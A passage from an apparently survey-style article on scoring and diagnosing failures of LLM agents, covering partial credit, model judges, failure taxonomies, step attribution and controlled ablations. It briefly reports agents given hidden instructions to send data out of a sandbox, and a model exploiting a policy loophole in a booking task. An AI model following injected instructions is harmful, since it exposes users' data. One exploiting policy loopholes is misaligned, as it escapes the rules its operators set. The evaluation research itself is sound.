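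Separate checks also showed what kind of failure was common. On tasks with explicit prohibitions, agents avoided every forbidden action or change in 91.2% of runs but met all the requirements in only 66.8%. Nearly three-quarters of the failed runs broke no prohibition, so most failures came from leaving out or mishandling something the agent was supposed to do.

A weak outcome check can hide even more. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) rescored 306 runs of Gemini-2.0-Flash on simulated tools such as calendars and weather services. The original score was based on words the answer shared with a stored reference, which usually only described the task. The new one checked the tools called, their inputs, the resulting state and the values in the answer. The success rate fell from 63.4% to 5.6%, largely because the model had rarely run any tools.

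### Objections to finer scores

Partial credit can reward an agent for steps that never complete the task. Suppose one agent always reaches three of four milestones but never finishes, while another finishes half the time and otherwise achieves nothing. The first has an average progress of 0.75 and the second 0.50, but a customer would prefer the second. Weighting milestones equally makes this worse when the early ones are easy. In the egg task, an agent earns a quarter of the marks for opening a fridge, which it might have done by chance.

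Fixed milestones can also penalise an agent for taking a valid alternative route. Ma and colleagues edited about 5% of their problems so that each goal had only one sequence of subgoals. This avoids the penalty by removing some of the choices an agent would normally have. Cao and colleagues found τ-bench tasks that left out legitimate solutions. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task that Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" by finding a loophole in the policy that gave the customer a better result.

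Stored procedures may also be wrong. In Gurram's benchmark, the stored sequence of calls contradicted the user's request in 360 of 945 tasks. Using those sequences instead of ones derived from the request would have lowered the agents' overall accuracy from 46.8% to 27.5%.

Evaluators can reduce this problem by defining milestones as states rather than actions, and by requiring a fixed order only where one step depends on another. *ToolBottleneckBench* (2026) accepts any order of calls that respects such dependencies. *UniClawBench* (2026) instructs its judge to prioritize completed checkpoints over the exact path, unless the task requires a particular path, for example for safety. Likewise, evaluators should count an omitted step as a failure only when the law, the policy or the instructions require it.

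Model judges add their own errors. In Yu and colleagues' study, 466 runs reached the right outcome by the wrong procedure, and 329 of them failed only because of the judge's verdict. An expert reviewed 120 runs to help refine the judge. The published percentages imply that the expert passed 27 of these runs, the judge passed 33, and both passed 23. The judge was slightly more lenient than the expert, so harsh judging probably doesn't explain the low scores. The judge may be less accurate on new runs, since these 120 helped refine it.

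Cao and colleagues checked their judge by reading all 131 airline successes it had rejected, and confirmed about 95% of the rejections. This check does not measure how many violations the judge missed. Gurram tried 17 combinations of judge and prompt, and their agreement with human labels ranged from 0.21 to 0.72, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The human labels were also unreliable. Gurram's automatic checker disagreed with them in 18 cases, and the correct tool results supported the checker in 16 of them and the humans in none.

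Programmed checks can be wrong too. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a τ²-bench task in which the customer asks for the total cost of two flights priced at $402 and $306, but the grader requires the reply to contain "1628".

Each extra requirement also lowers an all-or-nothing score, just as each extra step does. Yu and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 passed both outcome and procedure in 20.8% of runs when the software submitted the final request, and in 0.8% when the agent had to submit it. When they rescored the same runs without the checks on how the request was submitted, the second figure rose to 18.3%. Such a score can compare models under one set of rules, but the percentage means little without the list of requirements. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their own score treats a minor misstatement as seriously as a forbidden action.

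### Choosing a score for the purpose

For *ranking* models, success rate is usually best. The evaluator should include any compulsory steps in the definition of success and report a Wilson interval around the result. Pass^k is a useful addition for agents that serve customers. If most models score near zero, the evaluator should add easier tasks or report progress in a separate column. Averaging progress and success into one number would obscure whether a model was finishing more tasks or only getting further on tasks it still failed.

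For *diagnosis*, the parts of a score matter more than the total. The evaluator should record which milestones the agent reached, which checks it failed and how many of its actions were invalid. *ToolBottleneckBench* applies nine checks in a fixed order, from choosing the right tools to staying within budget, and records the first one that failed along with how the episode ended. Recording only the first failure makes the results easy to summarise but leaves out later failures, so keeping the results of all the checks is safer.

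For *training*, a model that almost never succeeds needs partial credit, because it would otherwise get the same reward for nearly every attempt. Where a solver exists, the developer can reward each step by how much it reduces the distance to the goal. These rewards add up to

(*d*₀ − *d*₁) + (*d*₁ − *d*₂) + … + (*d*<sub>T−1</sub> − *d*<sub>T</sub>) = *d*₀ − *d*<sub>T</sub>

so an agent that goes round in circles gains nothing. A reward paid every time the agent opened a door would teach it to keep opening and closing the door. The developer should also add a bonus for finishing. With a bonus of 1, the agent that finishes half its episodes would average 1.0, while the one that always stops after three of four milestones would still average 0.75.

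## Finding the cause of a failure by reading trajectories

A progress score shows how far an agent got, but not why it stopped. To find out why, evaluators usually read trajectories. They collect failed episodes, define categories of failure, and label each episode manually, with a rule, or with a language model. They then check that independent labellers agree, and count the labels.

### Labels and agreement

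Failure categories often come from the trajectories themselves. For *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), three experts labelled the same 50 trajectories of research agents, then merged and clarified the categories until all three agreed. The experts agreed more easily on failures that leave evidence, such as code that contradicts the agent's report, than on failures of judgement.

Reading trajectories is slow when they are long. *Failure as a Process* (2026) covers 1,184 failed runs of coding agents, from a dataset with more than 63,000 steps. A language model helped with the labelling, but two people independently annotated every failed run and discussed their disagreements.

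Researchers usually measure agreement with Cohen's κ:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the share of decisions on which two labellers agree and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. The coding study reached 0.78 to 0.94, which is high. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and two people decided which of 17 error codes applied to each of several dozen failed runs. The model agreed with the people on 88.0% of decisions, but κ was only 0.54. Solving the formula for *p*ₑ gives about 74%. Most codes probably don't apply to most runs, so two labellers who nearly always answer "no" will nearly always agree. The two people agreed with each other about as often as the model agreed with them, so the codes seem to be hard for anyone to apply.

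In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), Claude labelled 96 runs alone and rated its confidence as high for only 38 of them. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) reports agreement between a person and a model (κ of 0.72 and 0.81) separately from agreement between two people. This is sensible because a model's suggestions can influence the person who checks them.

Counting labels only in failed episodes can mislead. If 40% of failed episodes contain a malformed tool call, but 38% of successful ones do too, malformed calls explain very little. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) deals with this by also labelling 500 successful runs, using a prompt that does not reveal how each run ended. When each episode gets only one label, as in AgentFloor's table of failures on long planning, the counts also depend on the order of the categories.

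### Two taxonomies from business tasks

In *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) at the data company Surge AI propose that agents' capabilities form a hierarchy. They tested models on 150 customer-support tasks at a simulated shop for computer parts. The best model, GPT-5.2, completed 61% of the tasks. They sorted the failures into five levels.

| Level | Example of a failure |
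|---|---|
| Tool use | GPT-4o needed high-priority tickets but entered "high" as the ticket's status |
| Planning | Nova 1 Pro searched for orders by product name in a field that takes a product ID, without looking up the ID first |
| Adaptability | Gemini 2.5 Pro searched for the brand "Vortex Labs", which the database spells "VortexLabs", and told the customer that the shop did not stock it |
| Groundedness | Kimi K2 Turbo searched for orders from August 2024, although its instructions gave the date as September 2025 |
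| Common sense | A customer gave her account name so that the agent could find her, and GPT-5 tried to change the name on the account |

Weaker models failed mostly on tool use and planning, and stronger ones mostly on groundedness and common sense. Models in the middle failed at every level. This pattern matches the experience of many developers, but Ritchie and colleagues give no counts for each level, so its strength is hard to judge. Part of the pattern is unavoidable because, as they point out, a model that cannot search for a customer rarely gets far enough in the task to misunderstand that customer.

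The levels can be hard to tell apart. Nova 1 Pro once entered the loyalty tier "gold" as a customer ID, which the researchers classed as a failure of tool use. When it entered a product name as a product ID, they classed that as a failure of planning. The classification matters because the researchers recommend different remedies for different levels, such as more training data on function calls for failures of tool use.

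Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, started without any categories. The study covers three models on ten tasks with files, spreadsheets and databases, and Roig read 30 attempts by each model at each task, 900 in all. When a pattern appeared in a later model, Roig went back to look for it in the earlier ones. Four kinds of failure recurred:

- acting too early, for example by guessing the names of database columns instead of looking them up
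- being too helpful, by replacing something that does not exist with a plausible alternative
- using irrelevant data that happened to be nearby
- breaking down under load, with malformed tool calls or endless repetition

Roig concludes that size alone does not predict reliability. Llama 4 Maverick has 400 billion parameters but did only slightly better on some tasks than Granite 4 Small, which has 32 billion. Maverick uses only 17 billion of them for each token, though, so the comparison exaggerates the difference in size. DeepSeek V3.1 did best, and Roig credits this mainly to reinforcement learning after the initial training, because the older DeepSeek V3 has the same architecture and scored lower. That comparison rules out architecture as the cause, but not other changes in training.

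The two taxonomies overlap, but their categories don't match exactly. Roig classifies guessing a column name as "acting too early", but it could count as poor planning or poor groundedness in the five-level scheme. Evaluators therefore can't add up or compare counts from different taxonomies.

### Failures that a program can detect

Cui and colleagues collected 47,022 trajectories from text adventures for TALES, too many for anyone to read them all. They defined three competencies that an agent needs and wrote programs to detect failures in two of them.

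*Rule learning* means working out from feedback what the environment allows. The detector flags an agent that keeps sending exactly the same command after an error message, or that falls into a word-for-word loop. It doesn't flag an agent that rephrases a command, since the agent may be searching for wording that the game accepts. It therefore misses an agent that keeps trying the same bad idea in different words.

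*Situated awareness* means keeping an accurate picture of the current state. The detector replays the game and uses the game's internal records to check whether the agent tries to use something out of reach. Suppose the agent types "take lantern". If no lantern exists and the game has never mentioned one, the failure is a hallucination. If the lantern existed earlier but has since burned up, it is a stale reference. If the agent left the lantern in another room, it is a scope violation.

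*Strategic action* means choosing actions that lead to the goal with limited resources. Cui and colleagues did not build a detector for this because wasted steps look the same as exploration. Whether opening an empty drawer is a mistake depends on what the agent already knew, and some of that knowledge comes from its training data, which the evaluator cannot inspect.

The ten best models averaged 4.4 to 9.5 detected failures per game, compared with a median of 32 across all configurations. Higher-ranked models generally had fewer failures (a rank correlation of 0.87), partly because strong models finish the easier games early and have fewer steps in which to fail. Two large exceptions are Gemma 4 31B, which averaged 132.6 failures per game but scored 35.1 on the suite, and Llama 4 Maverick, which averaged 11.6 but scored only 15.5. Since no game lasts more than 100 steps, Gemma's average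 means that one step can count as more than one failure.

The detectors reveal little about what still limits the best models. In the first 100 steps of the hardest games, GPT-6 Astra averaged only 7.1 detected failures, but it earned less than half as many points as a known solution. Cui and colleagues conclude from reading trajectories that strategic action is the main bottleneck. In one game of Zork I, for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped scoring at step 71 and spent the rest of the game revisiting rooms and retrying failed actions. Their conclusion is plausible, but they reach it largely by elimination.

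An evaluator could use the number of rule-learning failures to decide which models to run for longer. In a test of seven models, those with more of these failures on the easier games tended to gain less on the hardest games when the step limit rose from 100 to 300 (a rank correlation of −0.82).

### The earliest decisive error

A category describes the kind of failure, but a developer who wants to repair an agent also needs to know where it began. This is the aim of *failure attribution*. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, studied it in systems where several agents take turns, such as one that plans and one that browses the web. They call a mistake decisive if correcting it would turn the failure into a success:

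Δ(*i*, *t*) = 1 if the original episode fails and the episode with agent *i*'s action at step *t* corrected succeeds, and 0 otherwise

The target is the earliest step for which Δ = 1. *Agent accuracy* is how often a method identifies the right agent, and *step accuracy* is how often it identifies the exact step.

This step is hard to find because agents recover from some errors. In one of Ritchie and colleagues' examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 used an invented email address to search for a customer, found nothing, and then succeeded with other details. The invented address was the first error, but it did no lasting harm. Zhang and colleagues' definition handles such cases poorly. It assumes that once a step is corrected, every later step is also made correct, so, taken literally, it would count a harmless early error as decisive. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by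 having the system itself continue from the corrected step.

Errors that the agent does not repair cause the opposite problem. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent clicked the wrong link at step 12, landed on an irrelevant page, and spent the following steps trying to recover. Those steps look worse than the click that caused them, so a method that judges each step separately will tend to place the error too late. The paper calls this *downstream contamination*.

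People find it hard to identify the cause of a failure too. Zhang and colleagues' Who&When dataset has 184 failed trajectories, 126 with at most ten steps and 58 with up to 130. Three experts spent 84 hours labeling them, or about 27 minutes per trajectory, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first answers.

### How often models find the right step

Zhang and colleagues tried several ways of having GPT-4o identify the agent and step that caused a failure. Their summary figures of 53.5% for agent accuracy and 14.2% for step accuracy come from two different methods. Reading the whole trajectory at once gave the higher agent accuracy but a step accuracy of only about 9%, while going through it one step at a time gave the higher step accuracy but an agent accuracy of about 32%. A model that reads the whole trajectory at once can apparently identify the agent responsible but has more trouble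 locating the step.

By October 2026, step accuracy had risen considerably.

| Method | Short trajectories | Long trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12–19% | 4–6% |
| GPT-4o, one step at a time | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, one step at a time | 32.0% | 19.0% |
| ReCast (Jin and colleagues) | 45.4% | 33.3% |
| SOAP (Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues) | 47.6% | 34.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, prompted | 46.0% | 39.3% |
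| GPT-5.6 Terra, prompted | 52.4% | 35.7% |

ReCast and SOAP both use the *hidden states* of a language model, the lists of numbers that it computes internally as it reads each step. Jin and colleagues trained a small network on labelled failures to recognise the decisive step from these numbers. SOAP learns from failed trajectories without step labels. It gives each step a suspicion score *S*, which is high when the step's hidden state has little in common with the patterns that ordinary steps share. It then corrects for contamination:

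new score of step *i* = *Sᵢ* + *γBᵢ*

*Bᵢ* is the average suspicion of later steps, weighted by the model's attention from each of them to step *i*, and *γ* sets the size of the correction. A suspicious late step therefore raises the scores of the earlier steps it depends on.

This correction raised accuracy from 39.2% to 47.6% on short trajectories, but only from 33.3% to 34.5% on long ones, even though contamination should be worse there. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues also used some labelled trajectories to choose settings such as *γ*, so the method still relies on some step labels.

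The last two rows of the table come from *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026). They suggest that prompting a strong current model works about as well as the specialised methods, though the studies used different test splits and the prompted models ran through a coding tool. The samples are also too small to rank the last four methods. SOAP's 34.5% on long trajectories is about 10 out of 29, with a 95% interval of roughly 20–53%.

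Scores on other datasets can be much higher. ReCast reached 91.4% on Who&When Pro, a dataset made by inserting errors into successful runs, partly because Jin and colleagues trained it on other trajectories from the same dataset. The inserted errors also seem easier to find, since GPT-5.6 Luna reached 63.6% without any such training.

Simple rules are a useful check on all these figures. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) scores steps by error messages, repetition and drift from the task. On the long trajectories, this rule found the right step 17.2% of the time, as often as a GPT-4o judge. *ReplayRCA* (2026) cites a finding that always choosing the last step is right 67–96% of the time on some datasets. On Who&When's long trajectories, it is right only 12% of the time.

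A diagnosis that names a step close to the faulty one may still help a developer. *DeFA* (2026) reports that one prompted model named the exact step in 27.2% of Who&When trajectories and came within three steps of it in 60.9%. Most of these trajectories have at most ten steps, so a guess in the middle would often be that close. Totals over many trajectories are more reliable than individual diagnoses. In the system that produced the long trajectories, all three of Zhang and colleagues' methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the most common source of failure, which may be enough to decide what to repair first.

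### Why asking the model may fail

Zheng and colleagues asked whether models lack the information to find the decisive step or have it but fail to report it. They trained a *linear probe* on seven small open models. For each step, the probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, and it selects the step with the highest sum. With the best prompt, Qwen 2.5 7B found the right step in 14.3% of short trajectories, while the probe on the same model found it in 47.6%. On long trajectories, prompting found it in 7.1% and the probe in 28.6%.

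They call this a "knows-but-won't-say" gap. In their view, the parts of the model that locate the error have little influence on the parts that write the answer. To test this, they found attention heads that tend to focus on the decisive step, took a vote among them, and added the result to the heads that most affect the output. This *grafting* raised Qwen 7B's accuracy to 30.2% on short trajectories, but only to 10.7% on long ones.

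The grafting result is good evidence that some useful information goes unused. The gap between the probe and the prompted model is weaker evidence, because only the probe learned from labelled examples. It may have learned patterns in the dataset, such as how early the decisive step usually comes. Even with a model as small as Qwen 0.5B, the probe reached 36.5% on short trajectories, which is hard to explain by a deep understanding of the failure.

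Zheng and colleagues also write that closed models do only modestly better than small open ones on long trajectories, but their results are 25–39% for the closed models and 0–11% for the open ones. Stronger models therefore seem to report much more of what they find. Nobody outside the companies that make the closed models can probe them to see whether they still find more than they report.

### What a label leaves open

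Whether an error is decisive depends on what would have happened if it had been corrected, but the annotators of Who&When judged this by reading trajectories. We therefore can't conclude from a label that correcting the step where a trajectory went wrong would have led to success, because the agent might have made another fatal mistake later.

There may also be more than one good place to intervene. An airline agent that misreads a booking and then cancels it without asking could have avoided the failure by reading carefully or by asking for confirmation. *ReplayRCA* points out that a dataset with one label per trajectory counts any other answer as wrong, even if intervening there would have prevented the failure. High step accuracy therefore means agreement with the annotators, which is useful but not the same as finding the cause.

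*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that tracing a failure to a step requires running the episode again with that step changed. Who&When Pro partly does this. It starts from a successful run and inserts an error, so the change that caused the failure is known (*Repairs for Whom?*, 2026). However, an inserted error may not resemble the mistakes agents make on their own.

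### Grouping tasks without reading them

Evaluators can also look for weaknesses using only the pass and fail results of many models. If the same four models fail two tasks and every other model passes both, the tasks may require something that those four lack. *FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) builds a table with a row for each task and a column for each model, then groups tasks with similar rows, giving a small weight to similar wording. A language model reads five examples from each group and suggests a name for the group.

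Saban started with 2,664 single-answer questions and 18 models, kept the 1,253 questions that at least one of four frontier models failed, and found 25 groups among them. To test the groups, Saban left out one model at a time and ranked its weaknesses from a small sample of questions. The ranking from 50 questions spread over the groups agreed well with the ranking from all the questions (Kendall's τ of 0.81). τ was 0.34 with 50 random questions and 0.64 with 50 spread evenly over the original benchmarks. With 100 questions, spreading them over the benchmarks worked as well as spreading them over the groups.

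The groups themselves are less convincing. All four frontier models failed 836 of the 1,253 questions, and 809 of those come from two sources, the exam questions of MMLU and the short Python exercises of MBPP. This would mean models such as GPT-5.4 all failed 71% of the MMLU sample and 91% of the MBPP sample. Models of that generation normally get most of both right, so a faulty prompt or grader more likely explains the failures than a lack of ability. More than half of the table's entries were also missing, and Saban filled them in with each model's average.

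The main test involved no tools, but Saban also applied the method to 630 trajectories of agents under attack, in which hidden instructions told the agent to send data out of a sandbox. One group stood out because a language model judge reported that 73–100% of the attacks had succeeded, while the sandbox recorded no network commands. Saban read the trajectories and confirmed that the judge was wrong. The agents had only described the malicious script or written it out without running it.

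## Finding the cause of a failure by changing one thing at a time

Reading an agent's trajectories can suggest why it failed, but confirming the cause takes an experiment. The evaluator holds the environment fixed, supplies one thing the task requires or removes the need for it, then runs the agent again and compares the scores. For example, if an airline's support agent keeps failing to change flights and the suspected cause is poor planning, the evaluator can give it a correct plan. A large rise in the score is then evidence that poor planning was limiting the agent's performance.

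In the product model of task success, *P* = *c*₁ × … × *c*₅, supplying capability *i* sets *cᵢ* to 1 and raises the pass rate to *P*/*cᵢ*, so the old rate divided by the new one gives *cᵢ*. An agent with planning at 0.6 and four other capabilities at 0.9 would rise from 39% to 66% when given the plan, and 0.39/0.66 is about 0.6. The same change would be much harder to detect in an agent with all five at 0.6, because its pass rate would rise only from 8% to 13%. An agent that cannot write a valid tool call scores zero with or without the plan, so an unchanged score does not rule out planning as a cause of failure.

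### What to change

| Change | What a difference in score is evidence about |
|---|---|
| Give the agent the plan | Planning |
| Describe the state in text instead of an image | Reading the image |
| Reveal the whole environment | Searching for information |
| Remove the partner | Communication |
| Remove a mechanism, such as a locked door | Working out or operating that mechanism |
| Test each operation alone | Combining operations |
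| Let the agent check its answer | Judging its own work |
| Make a tool fail once | Noticing and repairing errors |

Sinha and colleagues' running totals, which supplied both the plan and the knowledge, are an example of the first change. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) makes the second-to-last change by giving agents a tool that scores their current answer against the reference solution on request. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) makes the last change by injecting one fault at a chosen step, then compares the final state with that of a clean run by the same model.

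A hint in the middle of an episode might help an agent simply by interrupting a loop, whatever the hint says. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), a study of security agents, therefore runs each task three times from the same random seed: without help, with a message that removes the suspected obstacle, and with a placebo message at the same moment. It compares the last two with an exact McNemar test, which counts only the seeds where their results differ. If the results differed on eight seeds and the run with the real message succeeded on all eight, the *p*-value would be 0.008. If it succeeded on only seven of them, the *p*-value would be 0.07.

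Evaluators can also change a single step of a failed run. *When Failures Propagate* (2026) replaces the evidence that a search agent found at one step, then lets the agent continue from the next to see whether it recovers, which editing the old transcript can't show. Because an agent may act differently each time, *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) resamples the step and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* points out that several methods skip the rerun and have a language model judge from the transcript what a correction would have changed. Even a successful rerun may not identify the earliest cause, since *ReplayRCA* gives credit for any intervention that works, regardless of where the failure began.

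### A maze with removable parts

*Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments*, from November 2026, introduces MultiNet v2.0, a maze environment designed for this kind of experiment. The agent sees the maze from above and has six actions: turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, toggle and done. It knows the goal but not what any object does. The designers can add or remove four kinds of mechanism without changing the images, the actions or the scoring:

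- *Keys and doors* test whether the agent can operate something familiar. It picks up a key while standing on it, then toggles the door of the same colour from the next cell.
- *Switches and gates* test whether it can discover how something unfamiliar works. A switch is a circle on the floor, and toggling it while standing there opens a gate elsewhere.
- *Chains*, such as a switch behind a locked door, test whether it can do things in the right order.
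- *Distractors*, such as wrong keys and dead ends, test whether it can recover from a wasted trip.

A program checked that every maze had a solution and that no single distractor could make it unsolvable. An episode ends when the agent reaches the goal, when it has taken three times as many actions as the shortest solution needs, or when its position, its inventory and the mechanisms have all stayed the same for 30 steps.

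Before the main test, the researchers varied the setup on 15 separate mazes. Three models played each maze once in each of 12 setups, for 45 episodes per setup. The table shows eight of the setups.

| Change from the baseline | Mazes solved out of 45 |
|---|---|
| None | 27 |
| Extended thinking switched on | 30 |
| Prompt explains how each mechanism works | 25 |
| Agent plans several steps per turn | 20 |
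| No images of earlier steps | 14 |
| Compass directions instead of left and right | 12 |
| Agent gives its whole solution in one turn | 11 |
| No text description of the current state | 5 |

Removing the text description cut the number of solved mazes from 27 to 5, by far the largest effect. But the researchers left the description out of the main test because they wanted models to work out what each action had done by comparing images. This choice lowers the main scores and means they apply only to play from images.

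The main test used 50 other mazes, 35 of which had a switch and gate. Progress is the share of the shortest solution, counted in actions, that the agent had covered when it stopped.

| Model | Solved without a switch | Solved with a switch | Average progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 of 15 | 0 of 35 | 0.18 |
| Qwen 3.6-27B | 1 of 15 | 0 of 35 | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4 of 15 | 0 of 35 | 0.14 |
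| Claude Opus 5.5 | 7 of 15 | 0 of 35 | 0.34 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 15 | 0 of 35 | 0.45 |

The three older models solved 6 of 150 episodes, and the two newer ones solved 18 of 100. None of the five solved a maze with a switch, and in 38 of the 50 mazes, all five failed.

### Why the switches stopped them

The researchers used the agents' actions to narrow down the cause. The three older models toggled something 132 times. Two of these attempts flipped a switch, 15 opened a door and 115 did nothing. (The paper gives the same total for the 105 episodes with a switch and for all 150, but it must be for all 150 because agents also opened doors in mazes without switches.) The agents could reach the switches. In 38 of the 105 episodes, an agent stood on a working switch and could have opened the gate with a single toggle.

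Doors also have to be toggled, and the same models sometimes opened them. Kimi solved a maze that required a key, a door, a second key and a second door, in that order. The researchers conclude that the models could navigate, toggle and follow a sequence, but did not discover what a switch does.

The newer models' mistakes support this. Astra tried to pick up switches 63 times and never toggled one while standing on it. It also aimed 66 useless toggles at gates, as if they were doors. Opus 5.5 aimed 108 pickups and one toggle at switches. Both models evidently noticed the switches, so a failure to see them can't be the whole explanation, but they kept trying to operate them the wrong way. Only six actions were available, so a few experiments would have revealed the right way.

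Keys are a less reliable comparison than they seem, though, because a familiar object can also mislead a model. Opus 5.5 tried to pick up keys from the next cell 570 times and from the correct cell only 7 times. Picking up a key from the next cell is right in MiniGrid, the older maze software on which this environment is based. All eight of Opus 5.5's failures in mazes without a switch ended with this mistake.

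The most direct test would be to explain switches to the models and run the same 50 mazes again. Explaining the mechanisms did not help in the preliminary test, but that test used different mazes and gave the models a text description of the state. The researchers also acknowledge that they tested only one unfamiliar mechanism, had no human players, and showed the models just three earlier images. The three-image limit could matter for an agent that has to learn from its own failed attempts. In Opus 5.5's episodes, 472 of 2,599 prompts were identical to the one before.

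Each model also got stuck in its own way. In the last 30 actions before a failure, Opus 4.8 drove into a wall 91% of the time. Kimi increasingly returned to places it had already visited, and Qwen spent a growing share of its actions turning. A developer might give Opus better collision feedback, Kimi a memory of visited cells, and Qwen a better exploration strategy.

### Path length or mechanisms

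The researchers also asked which features made a maze hard for the three older models. For each feature, they calculated *R*², the share of the variation in progress that the feature accounts for after allowing for differences between models.

| Feature | All mazes | Mazes needing at most 45 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the shortest solution | 0.171 | 0.012 |
| Number of gates | 0.122 | 0.255 |
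| Number of switches | 0.104 | 0.247 |

Length appears to be the main obstacle across the full set of mazes, but it hardly matters among the shorter ones. A feature can explain differences in progress only to the extent that it varies. The full set includes many mazes that need more than 60 actions, on which average progress was only 0.07. Among mazes short enough for these models to have a chance, the mechanisms mattered more. For the newer models, which could manage longer routes, length explained almost nothing even across the full set (0.019 for Astra and 0.003 for Opus 5.5).

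A claim that "long tasks are the problem" should therefore specify the range of lengths and the models it covers. Comparing each maze with a copy that lacks only the switch would also be safer. The 50 mazes are not paired this way, so the researchers had to adjust for length statistically. After that adjustment, a switch and gate lowered progress by 0.57 for Astra, 0.38 for Opus 5.5 and 0.07 to 0.22 for the older models. The effect is smallest for the weakest models because they made little progress even without a switch and gate.

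### Single operations and whole workflows

An evaluator can also break a task into its operations and test each alone. *DUDA-Bench* (Song, Ni and colleagues, 2026) does this for diagnosing urban problems, such as sprawl and heat islands, from maps, satellite images and statistics. The researchers took 22 complete workflows from published studies and extracted 86 single operations, such as calculating an indicator or measuring a change over time.

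Three models each passed exactly half of the single operations, but their workflow scores were 0.277 for Qwen3.8-Max, 0.133 for Qwen3.8-27B and 0.091 for GPT-5.6-Sol. These scores can't simply be subtracted from 0.5, because an operation either passes or fails, while a workflow scores zero if the agent names the wrong problem and otherwise gets the average of its marks for location and evidence.

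Low workflow scores also don't prove that models have special trouble with coordination, because errors compound over several operations even when a model can combine them easily. The gap in workflow scores between models that score equally on operations is better evidence that something else matters, although 22 workflows is a small sample and models with equal totals can have different strengths. Song and colleagues found a plausible cause in the trajectories, where agents often knew what evidence they needed but never turned that knowledge into an analysis that would produce it.

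Which model did better also depended on the harness. Qwen3.8-Max did much better than Qwen3.8-27B in the harness used for the main comparison, but worse (0.097 against 0.165) in LAMBDA, a system in which several agents analyse data together.

### Leaving a requirement unstated

Instructions often include more detail than a real user would give. *GroundAct* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models in simulated rooms described in text, where some instructions omit a fact that determines what the agent can do. For example, "Move the dining table to the storage room" doesn't mention that the table is too heavy for one agent. The model has to notice the weight and assign a second agent, but it doesn't have to negotiate because it controls all the agents.

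The paper mainly reports that success falls from 85–96% when the instruction fully specifies the action to 29–53% when the agent must work out whether the action is possible. But the lower range comes from compound tasks, which also require tools and several coordinated steps. A comparison between tasks that tell the agents to cooperate and simple tasks that omit this instruction comes closer to changing one thing.

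| Model | Told to cooperate | Must notice the need | Compound tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.5% | 91.0% | 53.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.0% | 84.5% | 48.5% |
| GPT-4o | 90.0% | 77.5% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 82.0% | 63.0% | 36.0% |

Opus 4.6 lost almost no points when it had to notice the need for help, while DeepSeek-V3 lost 19. All four models did far worse on compound tasks. For the strongest models, most of the headline drop seems to come from combining demands rather than from inferring a single unstated one. Even this comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the two simpler categories contain different tasks.

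### Adding a partner

In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) compared how well 32 models solved small mazes alone and in pairs. In a pair, each player gets a map with about half the cells hidden, and both must agree on every move. Working in pairs therefore adds two demands, combining incomplete maps and communicating. To separate these demands, the researchers also gave a single model both partial maps.

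About a third of the models did significantly worse with two partial maps than with one full map. Nearly all did worse still when paired with a copy of themselves. Pairs of GPT-5 solved 97% of the mazes, but pairs of GPT-4.1-mini solved only 1%, although that model could solve such mazes alone. However, adding a partner also changed the procedure, since a model working alone planned the whole route and had a chance to review it, while a pair had to agree on one move at a time.

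A second experiment gave a better idea of the cause. Two copies of GPT-4.1-mini did much better when the stronger model o3 wrote the opening message before they took over. o3 had seen only its own half of the map by then, so it couldn't have given them the solution. In its message, it set out a coordinate system and asked for the missing cells. In one failed game between two copies of Grok 3, by contrast, one player wrote coordinates as row and column and the other as column and row. The start and goal looked the same in either order, so the mix-up was easy to miss.

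In some cases the grader made the gap look larger than it was, because pairs of Claude Sonnet 4 agents sometimes split up to explore separately. The instructions did not clearly forbid this, but the grader could not track it.

### Testing an explanation on new tasks

In these experiments, the researchers chose which possible cause to test. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for possible causes and part of the testing. A language model reads a failed trajectory and describes the error, the condition that triggered it and a correction. The system then builds *sibling tasks*, which keep the suspected trigger but change the subject, data or file format. For example, if an agent analysed a spreadsheet but stopped without saving the report, a sibling task might require the agent to query a database and save the result. The same agent attempts the sibling tasks, and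 a language model judges whether the error recurs.

The system tested 119 explanations this way.

| Result | Explanations |
|---|---|
| The error recurred in at least two-thirds of the siblings | 20 |
| It recurred in some siblings, but fewer | 26 |
| It recurred in none | 48 |
| The system tested fewer than three siblings | 25 |

Of the 94 explanations with enough siblings, only about a fifth described an error the agent made consistently, and half described one that never recurred. This is a good reason not to redesign an agent around a single trajectory. But an error that doesn't recur may still be real. An agent that makes an error in 10% of attempts has a 39% chance of not making it in nine attempts, three at each of three siblings.

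Huang and colleagues kept the suspected trigger and changed everything around it, so an error that recurs doesn't prove that the trigger causes it. An evaluator would also need to remove the trigger and see whether the error disappears. For example, an agent that fails to save reports regardless of the task may be stopping too early.

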